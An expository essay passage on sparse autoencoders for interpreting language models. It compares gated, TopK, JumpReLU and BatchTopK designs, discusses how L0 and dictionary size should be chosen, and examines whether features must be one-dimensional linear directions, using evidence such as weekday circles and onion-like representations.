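With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best activation is 1.75. A perfect reconstruction, $z = 2$, would use the same single latent but has a higher loss, 1 compared with about 0.94. This underestimate of the activation is called *shrinkage*. In this example every active latent is reduced by the same 0.25, so weak features shrink by a larger share than strong ones, and a feature with a strength of 0.25 or less disappears.

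Statisticians had described shrinkage in the 1990s. Wright and Sharkey pointed it out in sparse autoencoders in 2024 and proposed rescaling the activations after training. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of repair is enough. They froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and trained only new scales and offsets for its latents. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions improved only a little and remained well behind those of their proposed gated design. The L1 penalty had evidently produced worse directions as well as activations that were too small.

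### Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders

An encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how active they are. The *gated* autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates them. For each latent the encoder computes two numbers from the activation vector, a gate value $g_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$, and the latent's activation is

$$z_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

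The gate value and the magnitude use the same encoder direction with different scales and offsets, so the design adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies to positive gate values but not to magnitudes. Because an on-off gate provides no gradient for training, the loss also includes a term that rewards gate values that could reconstruct the activation vector by themselves. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't alter the dictionary.

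Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary autoencoders on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation to train, so they gave the ordinary ones 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. At many sites the gated version needed only half as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Human raters also judged the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The group claimed only that the two kinds of latent are comparably interpretable.

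Researchers at OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took up a design from 2013, now usually called *TopK*. Write $p_i$ for the *pre-activation* of latent $i$, the number that the encoder computes before it sets anything to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

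With TopK, the main loss is just the reconstruction error. A researcher who wants 32 active latents sets $k$ to 32 instead of trying one value of $\lambda$ after another. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for the latent activations that best reconstructed each vector. These tended to be larger than the encoder's own activations in ordinary autoencoders, but not in TopK ones. TopK also reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary autoencoders at the same L0, and about as well as gated ones.

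Gao and colleagues thought that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents was "likely suboptimal". The *JumpReLU* autoencoder avoids this by giving each latent a threshold of its own, $\theta_i$:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}p_i & \text{if } p_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present and 0.3 when the feature is absent. With a plain ReLU, the latent is wrongly active when the feature is absent. Lowering its bias by 0.3 fixes that, but also reduces the correct activation from 2 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes the wrong activation and keeps the correct one at 2.

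Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_0 .$$

This count had seemed unusable, and for a single activation vector, moving a threshold slightly still doesn't change it. But the average loss over many vectors changes smoothly as the threshold moves, because some pre-activations lie very close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of this average from the pre-activations in a narrow window around each threshold.

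"Jumping Ahead" compared three newer designs, gated, TopK and JumpReLU, on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents at three layers. JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design and as well as TopK or slightly better. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that are active on over a tenth of all tokens than the gated design did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. The paper called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" on existing methods.

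*BatchTopK* is a compromise between fixing the number of active latents per token and using a threshold. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that TopK assumes every activation vector has the same number of parts. During training, their autoencoder processes a batch of $n$ tokens together and keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across the batch. The average is still $k$ per token, but single tokens can have more or fewer. After training, a token's latents should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so they take the smallest activation kept in each batch, average it over many batches, and use the result as one threshold for all latents.

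The table applies these rules to two tokens and a dictionary of four latents. It leaves out the gated design because, with shared encoder directions, that design is mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU and differs only in training.

| Rule | Kept for token 1 (pre-activations 5, 4, 3, 0.2) | Kept for token 2 (pre-activations 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
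| TopK, $k=2$ | 5, 4 | 2, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$ | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

In practice, the number of latents BatchTopK activates varies widely between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B it again had the lowest reconstruction error, but JumpReLU did less damage to the predictions at two of the three sparsity levels. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people can interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how long different features last across a text, still uses BatchTopK to train all its autoencoders.

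All four groups reconstruct the activation vector with the same decoder equation as Bricken and colleagues. They changed how the encoder computes $\mathbf{z}$ and how training keeps it sparse. They still assume that an activation vector is a sum of directions, and that the sum to look for is one with few directions. Autoencoders with multi-dimensional units are a separate development that does change what a latent can represent.

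In their paper on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that sparse autoencoders "bake in the sparsity and linearity assumptions", so researchers who use them may draw wrong conclusions if those assumptions are false. They also said the method could remain useful even if superposition was wrong, provided its decompositions were accurate, sparse and interpretable. They were therefore less committed to superposition than to the form of the decomposition.

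The claim that sparsity leads to single meanings also survived, but with little new support. Researchers chose among the four designs mainly by reconstruction error at a given L0, and human raters could not clearly tell the designs apart. Some evidence favours TopK. Gao and colleagues automatically described latents by the short token patterns that activate them. The patterns for TopK latents matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the latents' activity, with only slightly more false positives, but this method can express only very simple patterns.

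### How many latents should be active

In the comparisons above, researchers treat L0 as something to trade against accuracy. They train autoencoders at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. They know that too many active latents make an autoencoder pointless, but below that level, all values seem equally legitimate in the plots.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that most researchers set it too low. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct value. Each activation vector was a sum of perpendicular feature directions, and the *true L0* was the average number of features present. The first experiment had five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

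An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. When they made the first feature tend to be absent when the others were present, these latents took on a negative component of that direction instead. They suggest that, in a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter in the same way.

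A smaller example shows why training does this. Two features, A and B, have directions at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Of ten tokens, four contain both features, two contain only A, one contains only B, and three contain neither. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per token.

- If the latents are A and B, the autoencoder misses one feature on each of the four tokens that contain both. Each miss adds a squared error of 1, for a total of 4.
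- If the latents are A and an equal mixture of A and B, the autoencoder reconstructs those four tokens perfectly. It also reconstructs the two tokens that contain only A. Its only error is 0.5, on the token that contains only B.

The wrong dictionary therefore has one eighth the error of the correct one. If two latents were allowed per token, the correct dictionary would have no error, and the mixture would have no advantage.

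Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary (4.88). They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it always lowers the error. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An autoencoder that started training with an L0 of 20 still found the right features when the researchers gradually lowered L0 to 11, but one that started at 2 did not fully recover when they raised it.

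This undermines the usual plots, because a researcher who chose by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary for the mixed one. It also weakens Cunningham and colleagues' argument that a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy is some evidence against a single correct decomposition, since the artificial data do have one and reconstruction error is a poor way to find it.

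For a real language model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder directions. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should overlap more, so they measure the average overlap between all pairs of the $m$ latents:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. In the artificial data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 text classification tasks, small groups of latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

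The agreement between the two measures is fairly good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence for any exact value. For one Gemma layer, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. The classification tasks also use concepts that people chose and labelled, so they show which L0 suits those concepts.

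Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume linear features throughout. They built their artificial data to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so no result on those data could have counted against it. They also suspect that a low L0 partly explains why other researchers had disappointing results when they tried to change a model's behaviour by activating single latents. If so, the problem was a poorly chosen setting, and those results don't count against the idea that sparse latents can have single meanings.

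### The size of the dictionary

In 2023, the two groups built their dictionaries for tiny models. Researchers expected a commercial model to represent far more features. If it did, a small dictionary would have to omit or merge most of them.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's current models. The largest had 34 million latents, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million of them were alive. The other 22 million, most of the dictionary, never activated on any of 10 million tokens. Such dead latents had already been a nuisance in the smaller autoencoders of 2023.

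Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this by starting training with encoder directions equal to the decoder directions, and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both changes, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

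They also measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$, and fitted this formula to their autoencoders for GPT-4:

$$L(n,k)=e^{\,-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{\,-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

Always guessing the average activation vector would give an error of 1. With $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16 million. As the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays at about 0.20, so according to the formula, no dictionary with 32 active latents would have an error below that. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error.

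They had not been sure in advance that there would be such a floor, which appears in the formula as a second term. One explanation they give is noise in the activations, which a dictionary can't compress. Another is that the activations contain "other kinds of structures". This would matter for the core, because the linear claim leaves out any structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. They did not pursue this second explanation in that paper.

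Gao and colleagues also found that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic", particularly for GPT-4. They thought that better techniques, more latents and more training might solve this. They therefore took the result as a reason to enlarge the dictionary further, although it could have counted against the assumption that each latent has a single meaning.

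This confidence in larger dictionaries depends on superposition, since without it most of the 16 million latents would have nothing to represent. Researchers have since changed how dictionaries are organised. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, for example, nest small dictionaries inside a large one, but they still have many more latents than dimensions.

### Layers, sites and targets

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders at several layers of small models. The larger studies that followed, including those on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, mostly used the residual stream at a single layer. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models because they wanted one with many features that was not specialised in predicting the next token. A dictionary for one layer can't show how the model builds that layer's features from those of earlier layers, and researchers outside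 the companies that built these models could not study them.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) responded with a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. It covers all 26 layers of the 2B model, all 42 layers of the 9B model, and three layers of the 27B model. At each layer of the two smaller models, they trained autoencoders on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Most of the autoencoders have between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and a few have about a million. There are over 400 of them, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later did the same for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion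 parameters.

Lieberum and colleagues assumed that activations have the same form everywhere, so they could train autoencoders the same way at every site. They had to rescale the activation vectors, whose sizes varied enormously between layers and sites, but they used the same loss and the same kind of decoder for each autoencoder. They had no separate account of what features look like in an attention layer or in an MLP. They state that several lines of evidence suggest "a significant fraction" of a model's activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions. This premise, which they kept fixed from layer to layer, is closer to the weak version of the linear hypothesis than to the strong one.

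Transcoders and crosscoders change what the latents must reconstruct. A transcoder for an MLP still encodes $\mathbf{x}$, which is now the MLP's input, but the error term in its loss compares the prediction with the MLP's output instead of $\mathbf{x}$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes this as reconstructing a sublayer's computation. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each latent a separate decoder direction in each layer the crosscoder covers. Both designs still require that few latents be active and still make predictions by adding up directions.

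### When does a setting express a core claim?

L0 is the hardest of these choices to classify. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a researcher who sets it to 50 for Gemma-2-2b has made a mistake. But a setting can have a correct value and still be part of Lakatos's protective belt, rather than the core. Saturn has a definite mass, and whether another planet lay beyond Uranus was a matter of fact. Assumptions about both belonged to the belt because astronomers were willing to change them to save Newton's laws.

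One revised choice is the fixed $k$ of TopK autoencoders. Taken literally, setting $k$ to 32 implies that every token contains the same number of features, a claim about the network that is almost certainly false. Bussmann and colleagues dropped the fixed $k$ six months after Gao and colleagues published their results, and nobody seems to have thought that this endangered the programme.

The core claim is that at some L0 far below the number of dimensions, most latents have one meaning. A bad result at one L0 can't refute this, because that value may have been too low or too high. Bad results across the full range would be much harder to explain away, because researchers could no longer blame L0, though they could still blame the dictionary size or the training data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a search of this sort on Gemma-2-2b, with L0 values from 10 to at least 2,000, and found a region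 where the latents were better.

L0, the number of active latents, also can't be raised or lowered very far without making the sparsity claim empty. When L0 is close to the number of entries in the activation vector, almost any dictionary can reconstruct almost any vector, so a good reconstruction is no evidence of which directions the network uses. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Several of their quality measures got worse at an L0 of 512. Someone who defended sparsity by saying that the correct L0 for this model is 700 would be abandoning the claim that each activation vector is made from only a few directions.

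Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, because it could contain a direction for every possible activation vector. Each vector would then be a sum of directions with only one term, which is as sparse as possible, but nobody would have learned anything about the network. So the core claim has to limit L0 and dictionary size together. A few latents must be enough, and they must come from a dictionary much smaller than a list of everything the network has processed.

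In artificial data, "the correct L0" is the average number of features present, which is well defined because the researchers put the features there. In a language model, it has the same meaning only if there is a fact about which features the model has. That assumes there is one true list of features, an idea many researchers have given up. Even if such a list exists, a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, and they suspect that the level was too high for some latents and too low for others.

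The other meaning is the L0 at which an autoencoder works best for some practical purpose. A researcher may set L0 to about 200 for Gemma-2-2b because the latents classify text best at that level, which assumes very little about the network itself. If they also say that the model represents about 200 features on a typical token, they are making a claim about the network that a colleague can reject while using the same autoencoder.

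## Must features be straight directions?

Every autoencoder described so far reconstructs an activation vector by adding up fixed directions. Linearity is the commitment behind that step, and since 2024 researchers have reported weekdays arranged in a circle, tokens stored by size instead of direction, and character counts laid out along a curve. How much these findings damage the core depends on what "linear" means. Researchers use the word for at least four claims:

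1. *Readability.* A linear probe can read the concept from the activation vector.
2. *Steering.* Adding a fixed vector to the activation vector changes the model's behaviour as if the concept had changed.
3. *Addition.* The activation vector is the sum of what the individual features contribute.
4. *One-dimensionality.* Each feature contributes along a single line, so only its strength can vary.

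The decoder equation assumes that features combine by addition. It doesn't strictly require features to be one-dimensional, because several latents could together represent one feature, but anyone who wants one latent per feature has to assume that they are. The encoder depends on features being readable, because it computes each latent's activation from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Training doesn't involve steering.

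### Formal versions of the hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the formal account that later work usually cites. It starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguishes three notions of linearity. In the subspace notion, the vector differences within all pairs for a given concept lie along one direction. In the measurement notion, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention notion, adding a vector to the model's representation of "He is the" changes the likely next word from "king" to "queen". The measurement and intervention notions are readability and steering, and the subspace notion is close to one-dimensionality. None of the three implies that a whole activation vector is a sum of features.

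Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and steering need different kinds of vector. Suppose the probe weights and the steering vector for some concept are both (1, 1). Doubling the second entry of every activation vector changes only the units, not the network's representation. The steering vector becomes (1, 2), because it has to move activations twice as far in the second entry, while the probe weights become (1, ½), because the probe has to undo the doubling. The two vectors no longer point the same way, so whether a concept has a single direction for both purposes depends on how one measures angles. Cunningham and colleagues treated the two directions as the same when they gave the encoder and the decoder the same weights.

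Park and colleagues proposed a way of measuring angles that connects the two kinds of vector. A language model's last layer scores every possible next token by comparing the activation vector with an output vector for that token. If $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are differences between such output vectors, their *causal inner product* is

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle = \gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma' ,$$

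where the covariance is taken over the whole vocabulary. Under this product, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be at right angles, and a probe can be converted into a steering vector.

This theory supports sparse autoencoders less than researchers' citations of it suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers only the last layer, while experimenters get their clearest linear results in the middle layers. The evidence from right angles is also weak, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the predicted geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

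The more useful clarification for the autoencoder programme comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah, who helped write "Toy Models of Superposition", says that its definition of a linear representation conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" only for the second claim, by which he means that features combine by addition and that making a feature more intense lengthens its vector without changing its direction. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions if its meaning depends on the vector's direction and its intensity on the vector's length. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt easily to such features. If mathematical linearity failed, however, he thought it would be "back to the drawing board", and researchers would even have to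 reconsider how to think about a network's weights.

He also recommends Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which mathematicians keep revising the definition of a polyhedron as counterexamples turn up. The book fits well, but critics of the hypothesis could cite it too, because it also describes people who rescue a theorem by redefining terms to exclude the counterexamples.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

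Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0 and Sunday as day 6. Day $j$ is then at

$$\mathbf{x}_j=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right),$$

and neighbouring days are about 51.4° apart. The network can add other features to these vectors without difficulty. But no single direction, however much one stretches or shrinks it, passes through more than one of the seven points.

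An autoencoder could cover the plane with four latents that point right, left, up and down. Monday would need one latent, and every other day would need two. The average over the week would be 1.86 active latents and an L1 sum of 1.27. If the autoencoder has a separate latent for each day, every day needs one latent and the L1 sum is 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, so the penalty favours the one with seven latents, just as it favoured a single latent for the vector (3, 4) in the earlier example.

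Seven latents are enough only if the network never represents anything between two days. If it places late Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday, and only one latent may be active at a time, $N$ evenly spaced latents leave an error of up to $\sin(\pi/N)$. With seven latents, this maximum is 0.43. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 32 latents, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 315.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. For a feature that fills out $d$ dimensions, with vectors of length $t$, a permitted error of $\varepsilon$ and at most $k<d$ active latents, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to

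$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

With one active latent, making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many latents for the weekday plane (an exponent of 1) and about ten thousand times as many for a five-dimensional feature (an exponent of 4). The L1 penalty also provably encourages using many latents, even when a few directions would be enough. If a dictionary already contains two perpendicular directions that span the plane, adding any third direction in the plane lowers the expected loss, as long as the penalty is not too large and the activations are optimal. The proof does not cover TopK autoencoders.

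Now replace the scalar latents with one two-dimensional unit. It has two decoder directions and two activations, and it counts as active or inactive as a whole. This single unit reconstructs all seven days exactly, along with every time in between. It also preserves the order of the days. "Two days later" is a rotation by 102.9°, whatever the starting day:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos 102.9^\circ & -\sin 102.9^\circ\\ \sin 102.9^\circ & \cos 102.9^\circ\end{pmatrix}$$

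With one latent per day, a description of the same calculation needs seven separate rules, beginning with "if Monday is active, activate Wednesday".

The seven latents are still easier for a human reader, who can label one of them "Monday" but has to look at the angle to interpret the two-dimensional unit. The latents also retain some of the circular structure, since someone can put the days back in order by comparing their directions. The cosine between the directions of neighbouring days is 0.62, compared with −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

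### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this fact to search for multi-dimensional features. Any two unrelated features could be bundled together and called two-dimensional, so they first had to define what counts as one. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they vary independently, and dog breeds might be reducible because each excludes the others. Points spread around a circle are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, and both are usually nonzero.

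Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders by the cosine between their decoder directions, then reconstructed activation vectors from each group's latents alone. In GPT-2, they found groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined measure of irreducibility. The circles were clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, so the full shape is more like a cone, as one would expect if a longer vector means a stronger feature.

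To test whether models use such circles, they were asked questions like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

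An intervention on Mistral and Llama changed the activation vector at the token for the starting day. It moved the point on the circle to the position of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. The plane of the circle evidently carries most of the information about the starting day that the models use here.

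The result doesn't depend on using labelled days to find the plane. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found by grouping latents at layer 8 of Mistral, using the labels only to fit a circle within it. At that layer, the intervention worked nearly as well as it had with the plane found from labels. Two layers earlier it worked much better, shifting the gap between the model's scores for the old and new answers by an average of −2.32, whereas the plane found from labels at layer 8 produced almost no shift. So the ordinary autoencoder had located the plane correctly but had divided it among many latents.

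They also checked whether any representations fall between the seven days on the circle. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lands on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side. Olah had suggested that such a result would favour treating the days as one continuous feature instead of several one-dimensional features that occur together.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones. They could not tell whether most such features have more than two dimensions, whether their search missed them, or whether few exist. Lee and colleagues list further cases, including a spiral that several models use for numbers in two-digit addition.

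### Onions and other curves

The weekday circle still satisfies Olah's definition. Some small recurrent networks store information in a way that is harder to reconcile with it. These networks, an older design, read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation vector at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest, with activation vectors of 48 and 64 entries, always learned to record the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction. The researchers compare the result to an onion because any direction cuts through several layers at once.

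The number 3.72 works in a similar way. It stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in order, each at a tenth of the scale of the one before. We can't extract the second digit by multiplying the number by a constant, because we have to remove the 3 first, like peeling an onion. The parts still add up to the whole, but a part's size now indicates its position rather than its strength. Shrinking the 7 to a tenth of its size gives a 7 in third place instead of a weaker 7 in second place.

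As Csordás and colleagues argue, this is a counterexample to the claim that networks always represent features as directions. Its relevance to language models is limited, because the networks were tiny, recurrent and trained on one artificial task. Larger ones, with 128 to 1,024 entries, learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though even these representations were compatible with an onion-like mechanism. The result may still matter for language models, because the onion was the only solution the networks found when they were short of dimensions, and under the superposition hypothesis language models are short of dimensions too.

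A curved representation is more surprising for character counts than for weekdays, because counts don't repeat and seem well suited to a single straight direction, with larger numbers farther along it. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless found in 2025 that a language model represents the number of characters in a line of text along a smooth curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites this result as one of many examples of curved geometry.

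Curvature can make a count easier to read. If three counts lie on a straight line at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), a linear probe with a threshold can pick out the largest or the smallest, but not the middle one alone. If the middle one moves to (0, 1), a probe can pick it out by checking whether the second entry exceeds ½. A network that must act differently at exactly 40 characters therefore has a reason to curve its representation of the count, even though this takes an extra dimension. Olah similarly suggests in his note that a model may fold a feature into more dimensions than its shape requires so that it can tell nearby values apart, and he warns against dismissing the small extra components as noise.

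Goodfire's 2026 post adds an experiment on steering. The researchers trained a small image model to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car driving around a valley, and found that the car's position lay along a curve in activation space. Moving the activation along the curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills. When they instead moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to an unrelated place where the line happened to cross the curve.

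The weekday circle shows why straight steering can fail. Halfway along the line from Monday to Friday, the vector has a length of only 0.22 and points midway between Saturday and Sunday. If length means intensity, this vector represents an unintended, faint trace of the weekend. The full step from Monday to Friday is still correct, so the failure at intermediate steps isn't evidence against addition.

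The same post shows how an ordinary autoencoder splits up a curve that is harder to recognise than a circle. Goodfire found a region of a language model's activation space that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 latents that reconstruct it have automatically generated labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', "Scientific paper sentences" and descriptions of triangles. It would be hard to guess from these labels that the latents belong together or that they represent rhyme. This is a single hand-picked example in a company post without error rates, and poor labels may be partly to blame. Still, people can easily regroup the latents for weekdays only because they already know that weekdays form a cycle.

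### Units with more than one dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi's repair is to make groups of directions the units of the autoencoder. If each group $g$ has an $n\times r$ decoder matrix $D_g$ and a list $\mathbf{a}_g$ of $r$ activations, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{g\in T}D_g\,\mathbf{a}_g ,$$

where $T$ contains the $s$ groups with the longest activation lists on that token. Sparsity now applies to groups, and a group may use all of its directions without any extra penalty. With $r=1$, each $D_g$ is a single direction and the sum has the same form as the ordinary decoder's. A further term in the loss discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

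An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared 4,096 trained groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token, to ordinary autoencoders with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, so that both kinds used the same number of directions. One test was whether the units for a family of concepts, such as weekdays or countries, reveal which member is present. A classifier that read a single group was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary autoencoder with up to six latents.

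The groups were worse in two other respects. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions preserved 98.7% of its predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the ordinary autoencoders. On an automated test of how well a short description predicts a unit's activity, the groups scored 83.2% and the ordinary autoencoders scored 86.3% to 88.4%. The lower score would be expected if a group's meaning depends on the angle, since the test considered only how strongly the group was active.

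In Mistral 7B, one group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. In contexts that called for a month name, removing the part of the activation vector in that group's subspace lowered the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing comparison subspaces left it at 84.7% or higher. The model evidently uses this subspace, although the remaining 40.9% suggests that it also uses something else.

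Researchers at Goodfire developed a similar design, the *block-sparse featurizer*, and applied it to vision models. It keeps the sparsity of an autoencoder but gives each feature a small vector instead of one number, according to the show notes of *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. A single rabbit feature, for example, has ears in one region of its subspace and faces in another. Balsam describes a model's activations as a sparse mixture of subspaces, some nested inside others, such as days of the week within calendar time.

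Nesting makes it harder to say where one feature ends. Dalili and Mahdavi found a group in GPT-2 that responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the same six-dimensional space. The group could represent one feature for calendar time or four separate features. The term that discourages unneeded dimensions doesn't settle such questions. In tests on artificial data, it reduced the effective dimensions of groups that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far more than one. Researchers therefore have to adjust group size as well as L0 and dictionary size.

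### Which sense of linearity survives?

We judge a weakened claim, under the rule given earlier, by which step in the method it justifies and whether anything could still refute it. The claim that features are one-dimensional justified treating each latent as a whole feature, but it has been refuted as a general claim. One can still defend it by describing a circle as a collection of one-dimensional features, one for every angle, or as a by-product of compressing features that tend to occur together. But the first description allows infinitely many features and gives no reason to prefer any particular set, so whether an autoencoder learns seven weekday latents or 32 depends on its settings. The second may be right about how circles arise, but it doesn't justify treating each latent as a whole feature, since Mistral and Llama use the position on the circle to answer questions.

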